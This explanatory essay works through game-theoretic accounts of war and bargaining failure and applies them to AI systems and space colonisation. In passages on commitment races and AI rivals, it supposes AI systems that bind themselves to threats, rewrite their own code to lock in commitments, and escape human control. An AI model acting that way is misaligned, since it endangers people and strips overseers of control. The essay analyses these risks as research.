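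### Hidden strength

Suppose only A knows how strong it is. It has either a 60 per cent chance of winning, as before, or a secret weapon that raises the chance to 90 per cent. With the weapon, A expects 90 − 20 = 70 from war, so it won't settle for less than 70. B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the weapon exists.

If B offers 70, A accepts whether or not it has the weapon, and B keeps 30. If B offers 40, an A without the weapon barely accepts and B keeps 60, but an A with the weapon attacks and B expects 10 − 20 = −10. The lower offer is therefore worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−10) = 46 to B. This is more than 30, so B makes the lower offer, which leads to war one time in five.

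B could ask A whether it has the weapon, but an A without one would gain 30 by lying, so B has no reason to believe the answer. Fearon emphasizes this motive to mislead because without it the two sides could share what they know before anyone fought.

An outsider who knew only what B knows couldn't predict which of these disputes would end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that this is true of disputes in general. It says that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

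### Promises about the future

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if the balance of power is about to shift. Imagine that the territory yields 100 a year for two years, and the winner of a war takes whatever is still to come. B has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20 per cent chance next year. As before, each side loses 20 if they fight.

Suppose A and B must divide 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight, each loses 20 and the winner takes everything not yet divided. B has a 90% chance of winning a war this year, but A would have an 80% chance of winning one next year. War now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 20 = 160 to B and 0.1 × 200 − 20 = 0 to A, so both would prefer a deal in which B takes all of this year's 100 and 65 of next year's. But A wouldn't settle for the remaining 35 next year, because it could then expect 0.8 × 100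 − 20 = 60 from a war. B can therefore count on at most 100 now and 40 later from peace, which is less than 160, so it attacks this year, while it is strong.

Fearon thinks wars like this one happen because A can't bind itself to keep its promises once it is strong. People often explain them by B's fear of A's growing power, but he thinks the growth alone isn't enough, because A would happily promise concessions while it is weak to avoid an attack.

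### A throne with two claimants

Some prizes are hard to split. One of Fearon's examples is which prince sits on the throne of Spain. He accepts that such prizes could lead rational states to fight, but finds this less convincing than the other two explanations. The loser can usually receive money or a concession on some other issue, and the two sides could also take turns or draw lots.

In the original example, both sides would do better by drawing lots than by fighting. A lottery that gives A a 60 per cent chance of the whole territory is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 20 more for each than a war with the same odds. But if B loses the draw and nothing binds it to accept the result, it will fight, because a war is still worth 20 to it and accepting would leave it with nothing. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem and not a separate explanation of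 war.

### AI systems at the negotiating table

The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, applies these explanations to AI systems that could change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It uses "cooperation failure" for interactions that destroy a great deal of value the parties could have kept, such as wars, coercion, and dilemmas in which each party follows its own interest and all end up worse off. The parties might be AI systems with far-reaching goals, or people with narrower but powerful AI tools. According to the agenda, the losses from failed bargaining could grow enormously as the parties become more capable.

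Advanced machines might remove some of Fearon's obstacles. Two countries that both trusted the same war simulator could use its forecast to settle who gets the territory, without fighting. Systems that could inspect each other's workings would find it harder to bluff. They might also be able to prove that they will keep a promise, which would have prevented the war over the shifting balance of power. But an AI whose abilities were improving quickly would be in the same position as the rising country, and its rivals might prefer to act before it grew stronger.

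Better inspection can also make matters worse. A doomsday device is only useful as a threat if other countries can see it, so better inspection gives countries more reason to build one. It also makes it more likely that a neighbour will discover the device before it is finished. The agenda leaves open which effect is stronger. In Fearon's account, countries fight because they can't bind themselves to a peaceful settlement, but parties that can easily bind themselves may do so too soon, and to incompatible terms.

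### Two demands for 60 per cent

Two parties, A and B, have to divide something worth 100. Before seeing what the other has done, each can irrevocably commit to demanding 60 or stay flexible and yield. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B yields | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | −100, −100 |

The game has the same structure as the settlers' dispute over the valley, but the possible gain from insisting is much smaller compared with the loss from a fight. As in that dispute, there is an equilibrium in which both parties leave the choice partly to chance. If x is the chance that B demands 60, A is indifferent between demanding and yielding when

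60(1 − x) − 100x = 50(1 − x) + 40x

This simplifies to 150x = 10, so x is 1/15. Each party demands 60 about 7 per cent of the time, and they clash on average once in 225 plays. Each gets about 49.3 on average, slightly less than the 50 each would get if both always yielded.

The parties would clash less often if a clash hurt them more. If each lost 1,000 in a clash, each would demand 60 only once in 105 plays, and they would clash about once in 11,000. But if the added harm fell only on bystanders neither party cared about, like the villagers in the settlers' dispute, they would still clash once in 225 plays.

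The low figure also depends on the parties' beliefs about each other being accurate. Suppose each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other will demand 60, when the correct figure is 6.7 per cent. Each then expects 52 from demanding 60 and 49.5 from yielding, so both demand 60 and are certain to clash.

### Commitments that may not hold

Schelling warned in 1956 that parties who commit without knowing each other's moves can end up in deadlock, and economists have since modeled the problem. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, both sides announce a demand at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side decides whether to back down, but it learns how much it would lose by doing so only after making its demand. If both would lose a lot, neither backs down and they miss out on the deal.

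According to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), the results are much more hopeful in models where everyone knows from the start what each side would lose by backing down. The parties reach an efficient agreement, and their commitments typically affect only who gets what.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's 2008 model is bleaker. Before the talks, each negotiator can try, at a small loss to herself, to commit herself to a demand, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If attempts always succeed, either one side takes the entire gain or conflict is very likely. If attempts sometimes fail, both sides try to commit to aggressive demands, and the talks break down when both succeed. The probability of this is q², which is 25 per cent when q is 0.5 and 81 per cent when q is 0.9.

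Both sides try to commit because an attempt has little downside. If the other side has successfully bound itself to take everything, a negotiator gets nothing whether she yields or not. If its attempt has failed, her own commitment wins her the whole gain. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that this result applies when people can commit only before the talks begin and can't be sure of succeeding. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments wear off over time. The two sides still began with incompatible demands, but they agreed once one commitment had lapsed.

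These models describe failed deals, in which the parties mostly miss out on a gain. Clashes are much rarer in the 60 per cent game because a party that faces a demand gets 40 by yielding and loses 100 by clashing. A demander who asked for nearly everything, including things its rival already had, could remove most of its rival's reason to yield and make the game more like the one in the 2008 model.

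In experiments, people have done better than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One player proposed a split and the other set the least she would accept. If the offer fell below that minimum, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both players could first bind themselves simultaneously to a minimum share. Both committed to about half, although theory predicted that responders would claim 10 euros and proposers wouldn't commit at all. By the later rounds they wasted almost none of the money. They did better than people who played without commitments.

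This is good evidence that the power to commit need not lead to deadlock. The players never met the same partner twice, so they had no reputation with a partner to protect. But they had several rounds of practice, small stakes, and an obvious fair split. Parties with very different values, meeting for the first time with enormous stakes, might have none of these advantages.

### The race to commit first

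In the 60 per cent game, a party can do better by not knowing what its rival has done. Suppose B has a spy who will report any commitment that A makes, and A knows about the spy. A can safely bind itself to demand 60, because B will hear about it and accept the remaining 40. Without the spy, the two choose simultaneously, and B expects about 49.3. B is therefore better off by about 9 without the spy.

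*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts with agents that choose every action entirely by its expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever they expect to profit and give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, and wants the others to learn of its commitment before they choose.

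An agent is "first" in this race if its rival's commitment doesn't influence its own. It could decide ten years after its rival and still be first, as long as it had learned nothing about the rival's commitment. An agent could also lose the race just by thinking. If it works out that its rival is probably stubborn, it will have a reason to yield, and a rival who foresees this will be stubborn. Both agents are therefore under pressure to commit before thinking very hard.

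Kokotajlo illustrates the danger with two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One counts it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

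The two rules often but not always agree. Suppose the systems must divide 100 units of energy, and A can use at most 50 while B can use all 100. The first rule gives them 50 each. The second gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 33 for A and 67 for B. If A has bound itself to the first rule and B to the second, A insists on 50 units and B on about 67, for a total of about 117. When they meet, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into a war that neither wanted.

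Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems that foresee this problem might not choose better commitments, because each benefits from committing sooner, although all would benefit if everyone learned more first. An AI might therefore make its most important commitments while it is still immature. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks us to imagine how badly that could have gone if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

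Another objection is that brutal threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could permanently commit itself by changing its own code, that others might verify the commitment more easily, and that some AI systems would be hard to punish and might be less restrained by concern for their reputation. For these reasons, the danger could be greater for AI than for people, but we can't infer its size from them. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, and he doesn't consider disastrous commitments the default outcome.

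### Would capable reasoners find a way out?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. He developed his own decision theory because he doubted the standard conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. He didn't believe that two perfectly rational beings who understood each other would be stuck with mutual betrayal, and he recommends the same suspicion about commitment races.

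In his own example, two people must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. One of them considers $5 each fair. If the other demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. She then expects slightly less than $5, so she gains nothing by asking for more, however early she commits.

The same policy works in the 60 per cent game. The demander loses 100 in a clash, so refusing slightly more than one demand in sixteen is enough. At exactly one in sixteen, demanding 60 has an expected payoff of 15/16 × 60 − 1/16 × 100 = 50, the same as asking for a fair share. But someone already committed to demanding 60 will keep doing so, and refusing them one time in sixteen lowers the refuser's expected payoff from 40 to about 31.

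Kokotajlo largely agrees with Yudkowsky about agents who deserve to be called rational. He worries about agents who look only at consequences and so would not refuse a demand that can no longer change. He thinks people might build such an agent anyway, because the standard theories of rationality that experts would use tell an agent to choose the best response to whatever the others are doing. A system might also reason this way early in its development and make lasting commitments before its reasoning improved.

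He has nevertheless become fairly optimistic. The more agents punish unfair demands, the less anyone gains by making them. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. He expects powerful AI systems to create their own norms and institutions, perhaps after some fighting. But he still considers the risk high enough to make it one of his main priorities.

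Another participant in the exchange, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one game, but this participant doesn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory. That seems to me the main weakness in Yudkowsky's position, because his policy assumes that $5 is the fair amount, while the two systems dividing energy disagree about what is fair.

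### Choosing a plan in advance

Some people hope that *updatelessness* will solve the problem. An updateless agent follows whatever plan looked best from its original point of view, even if it later learns that the plan will leave it worse off. Suppose a stranger tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for $100. On tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $100. An ordinary agent would want to promise in advance to pay, because without a promise it would refuse on heads. An updateless agent would pay on heads without having promised.

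An agent like this doesn't need to rush to bind itself, since it already acts as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that this doesn't end the race, because the best plan depends on what the agent believed at the start. If two updateless agents both start out almost certain that the other will give way, each may plan to demand 60 whatever it learns later. Even if they then discover that they have made the same plan, neither changes what it does.

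Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it will use what it learns only in ways its earlier self would have approved. Soto agrees but thinks the difficulty is deciding which actions should depend on which information. An agent that lets its demand depend on its rival's can avoid a clash but may be exploited, while one that doesn't can't be exploited in this way but may clash. No rule settles the choice for every set of starting beliefs, so agents who start with different beliefs may make incompatible choices.

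Soto argues that an agent can't solve this problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, a rival can exploit it just as before. Otherwise, the agent had to make the decision in advance, while it still knew very little.

Soto also questions whether greater intelligence will help. As a system improves at Go, it gets better at beating humans but no better at beating a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing the copy, because smarter parties can find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to take a little more than their share. Soto denies only that superintelligent systems are very likely (more than 80 per cent) to coordinate easily. He doesn't predict that they will fail, and he thinks practical measures could reduce the problem a great deal.

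### When a fair policy isn't the best one

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. He thinks many people picture the prisoner's dilemma when they talk about cooperation. In that game, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal, and two programs that can read each other's code can each cooperate on condition that the other does. In the 60 per cent game, three divisions waste nothing (60–40, 50–50 and 40–60), but the parties disagree about which to choose. A solution to problems like the prisoner's dilemma is therefore only weak evidence that problems like the 60 per cent game can be solved.

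Yudkowsky's policy of making fair demands and sometimes refusing unfair ones would solve the problem if nearly everyone adopted it and agreed on what was fair. It would also work if the other party always adjusted its behaviour to the policy it faced. DiGiovanni doubts that we can count on either condition. The table shows what three policies would yield against a rival that adjusts and against one that has already bound itself to demand 60.

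| A's policy | Rival adjusts | Rival is bound to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Always demand 60** | 60 | −100 |
| **Demand 50, refuse 60 about one time in sixteen** | 50 | 31 |
| **Yield to any demand** | 40 | 40 |

If A thinks that fewer than about 7 per cent of its possible rivals have bound themselves and that the rest will adjust, always demanding 60 has the highest expected value. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone demands 60, and the belief that most rivals would adjust is false. Rivals who follow the fair policy make always demanding 60 less attractive, since A can't get more than about 50 from them. The chance of peace therefore depends heavily on which kinds of agents exist and what they believe about each other, and nobody has data on either for AI systems this powerful.

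DiGiovanni points out that no way of bargaining works best against every opponent, so capable agents may not all settle on the same one. A system that had dealt mostly with opponents who gave in easily would learn different lessons from one that had dealt with stubborn rivals. Even two systems that accepted the same decision theory might bargain differently, because they modeled their situation differently or paid attention to different evidence.

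Yudkowsky has another proposal for parties who disagree about fairness. Each starts from the division it considers fair, then makes a series of counteroffers that are increasingly worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. Suppose A and B each think they deserve 60 out of 100. A offers 60 for itself and 40 for B, then 49 and 39, then 38 and 38. B makes the same offers with the shares reversed, and they meet at 38 each. They have wasted 24 rather than the full 100, and neither has gained by insisting on 60, since it could have had 40 by accepting the other's first offer.

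DiGiovanni thinks this procedure has attractive properties but that some agents would refuse to take part. He imagines an AI called Friendly that shares our values and one called Clippy that doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down to avoid a war. If Clippy agreed to the procedure, Friendly would know that the worst outcome had been ruled out and might demand more. Clippy therefore expects to do better by staying out.

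Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy takes part. To believe that promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, and DiGiovanni thinks this may be harder to verify than most commitments. A reader suggested leaving such puzzles to the AI systems, which should be better at them than we are. DiGiovanni answered that skill at other problems doesn't guarantee skill at this one, and that the people who build the first powerful systems might lock them into bad commitments before the systems could work it out.

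## Can an outcome that everyone hates persist?

A bad commitment can lead to a single disastrous clash. Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can also fall into a pattern that hurts all of them, and keep it up indefinitely because each expects the others to punish anyone who stops.

### The folk theorem

The mathematics behind this worry is better known as an explanation of cooperation. If two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma ten times and both know that the tenth round is the last, they won't cooperate. They will betray each other in the tenth round whatever has happened before, so cooperating in the ninth can't win cooperation in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. But if the game has no known end, both can cooperate on the understanding that one betrayal will end cooperation for good, because a patient player then loses more by betraying than she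 gains.

Results of this kind go by the name of *folk theorems*. According to *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, game theorists already knew the idea in the 1950s but didn't write it up until the 1970s. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) gives an informal version for games that repeat for ever. Any set of average payoffs can result from some Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

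- **Feasible:** the players could get these averages by playing some mixture of the game's possible outcomes.
- **Individually rational:** every player gets more than her *minimax payoff*, which is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do.

Suppose the two settlers from the earlier example dispute their valley every year. An even split is worth 5 to each, and a fight is worth −10 to each. A settler who gives way gets at least 2, so 2 is the minimax payoff. Now suppose their custom is to split the valley for five years and fight in the sixth. Each averages (5 × 5 − 10)/6 = 2.5 a year, half of what they would get under permanent peace.

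If settler A gives way in a fighting year, she gets 2 instead of −10, a gain of 12. But if B responds by insisting every year from then on, A gets 2 a year instead of an average of 2.5, and after 24 years she has lost the 12 she gained. B is willing to carry out this punishment because it earns him 8 a year. If both settlers are patient enough, neither will break the custom alone. A fight every fourth year would average only 1.25, and no equilibrium could sustain that, because either settler would do better by always giving way.

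### A hundred dials

Jessica Taylor published a more extreme example in 2023. A hundred prisoners sit in cages, each with a dial that can be set from 30 to 100. Everyone's temperature, in degrees Celsius, is the average of the hundred settings. The prisoners' bodies repair themselves, so nobody can escape by dying, and each prisoner wants only to be cooler. In a single round they would all choose 30, since turning down a dial always lowers the temperature.

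But the game repeats forever, and the prisoners follow a rule. Everyone plays 99. If anyone plays less than 99, everyone must play 100 in the next round as punishment, and then they return to 99. If anyone plays less than 100 in a punishment round, another punishment round follows.

The worst the other 99 prisoners can do to a prisoner is set their dials to 100 while he sets his to 30, which makes the temperature (99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3. An average of 99 is slightly better than that, so it meets the folk theorem's conditions. The table shows what a prisoner gains by disobeying once and setting his dial to 30.

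| | If he obeys | If he disobeys | Gain now | Loss next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary round** | 99 | 98.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
| **Punishment round** | 100 | 99.3 | 0.70 | 1 |

The loss is 1 degree in both cases, because the next round will be at 100 instead of 99. So if a degree in the next round matters to each prisoner at least 0.70 times as much as a degree now, obeying is best in every round, including the punishment rounds. Taylor's rounds last ten seconds, so this takes very little patience. Disobeying in every round doesn't help either, because after one round at 98.31 degrees, the rebel would face 99.3 in every later round instead of 99.

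*Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* uses a harsher rule, under which one act of disobedience leads to 100 for ever. Nobody would want to carry out that threat, because once the endless punishment has begun, nothing can make the future any worse, and each prisoner would do better to turn his dial down. One reader thought that the 99.3 limit would also defeat any attempt to punish those who don't punish, but the one-round rule avoids this problem because the prisoners who obey it get back to 99.

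A less extreme arrangement is easier to maintain. If the usual setting were 80 and the punishment still 100, each act of disobedience would raise the temperature by 20 degrees in the next round. The arrangement would hold even if the prisoners cared only 3.5% as much about the next round as about this one.

### Would anyone end up there?

The folk theorem shows that such equilibria exist, but it gives no reason to expect them. Punishment could just as well keep the prisoners at 31. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* treats the example as evidence of how little Nash equilibrium can predict in repeated games, and does not explain how people would come to adopt such a strange rule.

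One of its readers ran a small simulation. Each agent followed one of four policies: always 30, always 100, the punishing rule, or random settings. At each step, an agent had a one in eight chance of choosing again, favoring policies that had brought better results. In all ten runs, every agent settled on 30 within 10,000 steps. This supports the view that learners wouldn't drift into the bad arrangement. But the agents started with random policies, so the simulation didn't test whether a group already at 99 could get out. Another reader asked about that case, but nobody reported a result.

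A Nash equilibrium also rules out only the gains a player could make by acting alone. If two prisoners agree to play 30 for ever, the other 98 can't keep the room hotter than 98.6, which is already better than 99. Others would then have good reason to join them. Players who can talk should therefore find it easy to leave this equilibrium. But if the usual setting were 80 instead of 99, 29 prisoners would have to rebel together to be sure of gaining.

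The prisoners' willingness to punish might also fade. A prisoner who secretly decides never to punish loses nothing as long as everyone obeys, so many could decide the same before anyone noticed. Occasional mistakes, such as a dial slipping, would work against this by giving the prisoners regular practice at punishing, and those who didn't join in would prolong the heat.

A different doubt concerns computation. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with three players is intractable in general, unless a large class of apparently hard problems, known as PPAD, has fast solutions. They showed that a repeated game with one extra player is as hard to solve as a one-shot game without that player, and one-shot games are already hard with two. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents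 in Repeated Games* (2026) mentions that with three or more players, it is hard in general even to calculate a player's minimax payoff, which determines how severely the others could punish her.

These results concern the hardest games, and *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) notes that computers can often solve repeated games quickly in practice. The problem also becomes easy if the punishers can coordinate their moves. The dial game is easy too, since its rule fits into a few sentences. Intractability does make it less plausible that players will reason their way into a particular equilibrium of a complicated game, but this applies to good equilibria as much as bad ones, and people who follow a custom don't need to compute anything.

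### Punishing the people who won't punish

Two rebels can defeat the dial rule because the prisoners can't punish one person without heating the whole room, themselves included. Real groups can target penalties more precisely.

Suppose each prisoner can also give any other prisoner an electric shock, which hurts as much as one extra degree and does the sender no harm. The new rule is to play 99, to shock anyone who plays less, and to shock anyone who fails to give a required shock. Two rebels who play 30 cool the room by 1.38 degrees, but each receives 98 shocks. If the rebels don't shock anyone back, they are better off only if at least 60 of the 100 prisoners join the rebellion. The rebels would also have to organise it among people who are required to punish them for trying.

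Social pressure helped sustain duelling even among some people who opposed it. Before his duel with Aaron Burr in 1804, Alexander Hamilton wrote that he opposed duelling on moral and religious grounds but feared that refusing would end his usefulness in public life. He was probably right about how others would have treated him. He fought and was killed. Duelling lasted for centuries but eventually died out, so this kind of pressure need not be permanent.

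People may end up in a terrible arrangement because they inherited it. A reader of *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* imagines that the prison was once freezing, so choosing 99 degrees helped everybody and it made sense to punish people who didn't. The prison slowly warmed up, but by then the prisoners had a taboo against questioning the rule. This seems the most realistic origin for such a trap, and it suggests that the danger is greatest where conditions change and people can't discuss their customs safely.

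The folk theorem's second condition limits how bad things can get for the players. If the prisoners could leave, for example, no rule could hold them at 99. But the condition doesn't limit how bad things can get for bystanders, such as the villagers in the settlers' dispute.

### Mistrust between the stars

The prisoners know that they all want the same thing, but Torres describes a trap for parties that don't know what the others want. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), a short version of a paper in the journal *Futures*, Torres argues that spreading through space could make humanity's annihilation more likely.

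The argument rests on the *security dilemma*, in which one side arms to protect itself, the other takes this as preparation for an attack and arms too, and both end up less safe. Suppose two settlements each get 10 if neither is armed and 4 if both are. If only one is armed, it gets 8 and the other gets −50. Neither wants to dominate the other, since 8 is less than 10. But if the chance that the neighbour is arming is q, staying unarmed is worth 10 − 60q on average and arming is worth 8 − 4q, so a settlement does better on average by arming once q exceeds 1/28, or about 3.6 per cent. Once both have armed, neither can safely disarm alone, because its payoff would fall from 4 to −50.

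Torres gives several reasons to expect this between distant settlements:

- **Divergence.** Natural selection, and above all the deliberate redesign of bodies and minds, would split humanity into many species with different cultures and emotions. They would find it hard to read each other's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious at all.
- **Delay.** Gliese 581 d, a possible planet that Torres uses as an example, is 20.4 light-years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back.
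- **No common authority.** Citizens of one country can rely on police and courts, but a government can't keep order if its officers arrive a century late.
- **Powerful weapons.** Settlements might redirect asteroids or build weapons that nobody can yet imagine, and defences have often lagged behind.

Deterrence might keep the peace without a government, as it arguably did in the Cold War. But Torres thinks it would fail among billions of species, because the victim of an attack might not know whom to retaliate against. A settlement could then strike first because it fears a rival's future strength, a fear that can also lead to preventive war on Earth.

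In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher reads Torres as arguing that peace in space requires a common authority, that no such authority is possible, and that settlers therefore can't avoid the possibility of catastrophic war. People on Earth can't avoid that possibility either, so this conclusion doesn't show that settling space makes war more likely. Showing that would require a stronger version of each premise.

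### Testing the premises

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Cirkovic 2018). He points out that redesigned minds will probably diverge on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach. He also thinks that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection that engineered minds may lack.

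His point about Earth is good, because if divergence is dangerous, distance from one's neighbours may be the best protection available. But his point about aggression doesn't answer the security dilemma. Fear and uncertainty are enough to cause one, and neither settlement in the example was aggressive.

On delay, Cirkovic accuses Torres of lumping very different distances together. Messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours, which would hardly hinder government. He says the delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. In his view, delays would have the effects Torres describes only across the galaxy or beyond. The comparison with empires seems generous, because a Roman official could expect an answer within months. It works if lives become long enough, since twenty years is about the same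 share of a ten-thousand-year life as two months is of an eighty-year life.

The lack of a common authority may matter less than Torres thinks. Countries have no government above them, yet most pairs of countries are at peace most of the time. Some scholars attribute this to democracy, others to trade. According to Danaher, Torres replies that space settlements won't necessarily be democracies or trade with each other. That is true, but it shows only that war would be possible. Settlements too far apart to trade would also have little to quarrel about. Danaher asks why he should care what his neighbours 200 light-years away are doing, and suggests that people crowded together on one planet have more reason to fight.

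The most extreme weapons may not be possible. Cirkovic calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy and take tens of millions of years. But Torres's argument doesn't depend on a weapon of that size, since an ordinary asteroid could devastate a planet.

One hypothetical weapon that would spread by itself is *vacuum decay*, a collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that with perhaps hundreds of thousands of independent settlements, somebody would almost inevitably set off a galaxy-ending disaster of this kind. If each of 100,000 settlements had a one in a billion chance of doing so each year, the chance of a disaster within 10,000 years would be about 63 per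 cent. More settlements add to this risk only if such disasters are physically possible, and Cirkovic says that whether our vacuum is stable is still pure speculation.

### Does distance favour the defender?

Cirkovic thinks "interstellar warfare" is close to a contradiction in terms. An invader would have to carry everything across light-years, while the defenders would have better information, shorter supply lines and more forces already there. They could also destroy whatever the invader had come for. Plunder would make no sense when billions of stars are undefended. He allows an exception where one side has vastly better technology, which he thinks unlikely between two branches of humanity. He expects fanatics to spread their beliefs by radio, which would take far fewer resources than a crusade.

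This is convincing for wars of conquest, but Torres is mainly worried about pre-emptive destruction, which is much easier because the attacker doesn't need to occupy anything or bring anyone home. A one-tonne object travelling at a quarter of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 700 megatons of TNT, more than ten times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Any civilisation with interstellar ships that fast already has such a weapon.

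Distance still gives the attacker a reason to hesitate. An observer on Earth sees Gliese 581 as it was 20 years ago, and a strike at a quarter of light speed would take another 80 years to arrive. By the time it landed, the attacker's information would be a century out of date. The target might have spread to a dozen hidden bases by then, any of which could retaliate. It might equally have built a weapon of its own, which is what the attacker feared. Distance therefore seems to favour the defender strongly against conquest, but much less clearly against destruction. The balance depends on how easily a civilisation can disperse and hide, which nobody knows yet.

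Torres also assumes there are no spacefaring aliens. Cirkovic replies that if there are, staying at home would leave humanity an easy target in the wars Torres predicts.

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, lists Torres's paper among arguments that space settlement is an s-risk, and takes no side on whether settlement would be good on balance. The s-risk label fits the argument about conflict poorly, because the wars Torres describes would mostly kill people and the arms races would mostly waste resources. Survivors would suffer, and according to the *Futures* paper civilisations would live in "perpetual anxiety" even between wars, but people killed quickly would not suffer for long. The paper also mentions settlers who might run simulations full of suffering, or spread wild animals to new worlds. Those harms could occur without war, and they depend on how many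 settlers there are and what they care about.

### Competition without malice

A harmful practice can also take over without threats or mistrust, because it is profitable. Those who refuse it grow more slowly than those who use it and eventually own very little.

Suppose some settlements use conscious software workers that suffer, and their economies grow by 3 per cent a year. The rest refuse to use them and grow by 2 per cent. At the start the refusers hold 99 per cent of all wealth. The settlements that use the workers catch up after about 470 years, and after about 940 they hold 99 per cent. This happens without anyone changing their mind or attacking anyone, even though most people at the start would have hated the result.

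Cirkovic offers a similar point as reassurance. He imagines one machine that maximises paperclips and another that maximises spaceships. The spaceship builder would win any realistic contest between them and leave more descendants, so he expects pointless goals like paperclip-making to die out. But this argument favours whatever spreads fastest, which need not be kind. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim that engineered minds will escape the effects of natural selection, because it describes selection among whole civilisations.

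The winners could cause suffering without being cruel. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* compares an indifferent superintelligence to the many brilliant people who know what eating meat does to farm animals but don't care enough to stop.

This trap depends on several conditions, and the most doubtful is that workers who suffer are more efficient. A worker that feels nothing might do the same job as well or better, just as cheap substitutes may one day replace meat. Even a competitor who didn't care about suffering would then have no reason to keep the suffering workers. The refusers could also save more of their income to match their competitors' growth, or use their early lead to ban the practice or tax away its advantage. With 99 per cent of the wealth, they could probably enforce a ban or tax, at least against settlements within reach.

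They would have to act early. In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), Caleb Peppiatt counts founding independent colonies that can expand further as an effectively irreversible step. Once such colonies have spread over many light-years, a tax collector would face the same delays as Torres's police.

If the link between suffering and efficiency holds, competition leads to suffering more directly than the other two traps do, because a competitor that profits from workers who suffer has a reason to keep them alive and to make more of them. Punishment can sustain a pointless ceremony as easily as torment, and a war between settlements leaves mostly ruins.

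## What would make a conflict cause vast suffering and not just destruction?

Since a war mostly leaves ruins, anyone who expects a conflict to cause suffering on an astronomical scale needs several further premises:

1. Powerful agents with opposed aims exist at the same time.
2. They can bind themselves credibly to carry out threats.
3. Some of their bargains fail.
4. The harm that follows is suffering, because one of the parties cares about it.
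5. Somebody can create beings that suffer, cheaply and in vast numbers.
6. Nobody stops it.

If each premise had a 50 per cent chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all six are true would be one in 64. At 80 per cent each, it would be about one in four, and at 20 per cent each, about one in 16,000. Nobody has measured any of these chances, but some of the premises have much better evidence than others.

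### Will there be rivals?

States with opposed aims and enormously destructive weapons have coexisted since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The case for AI rivals of this kind is theoretical. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a growing belief in the United States that it is racing China to build AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, although they don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If two programmes succeeded at the same time, they would produce two powerful rivals. People and an AI that had escaped their control might also become rivals, and face the kind of security dilemma that Torres expects between distant settlements.

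The best argument against this premise is that one system may win outright. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, a short lead could become permanent, and the winner would have no rivals to threaten. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but also cite analysts who expect espionage to erase any lead.

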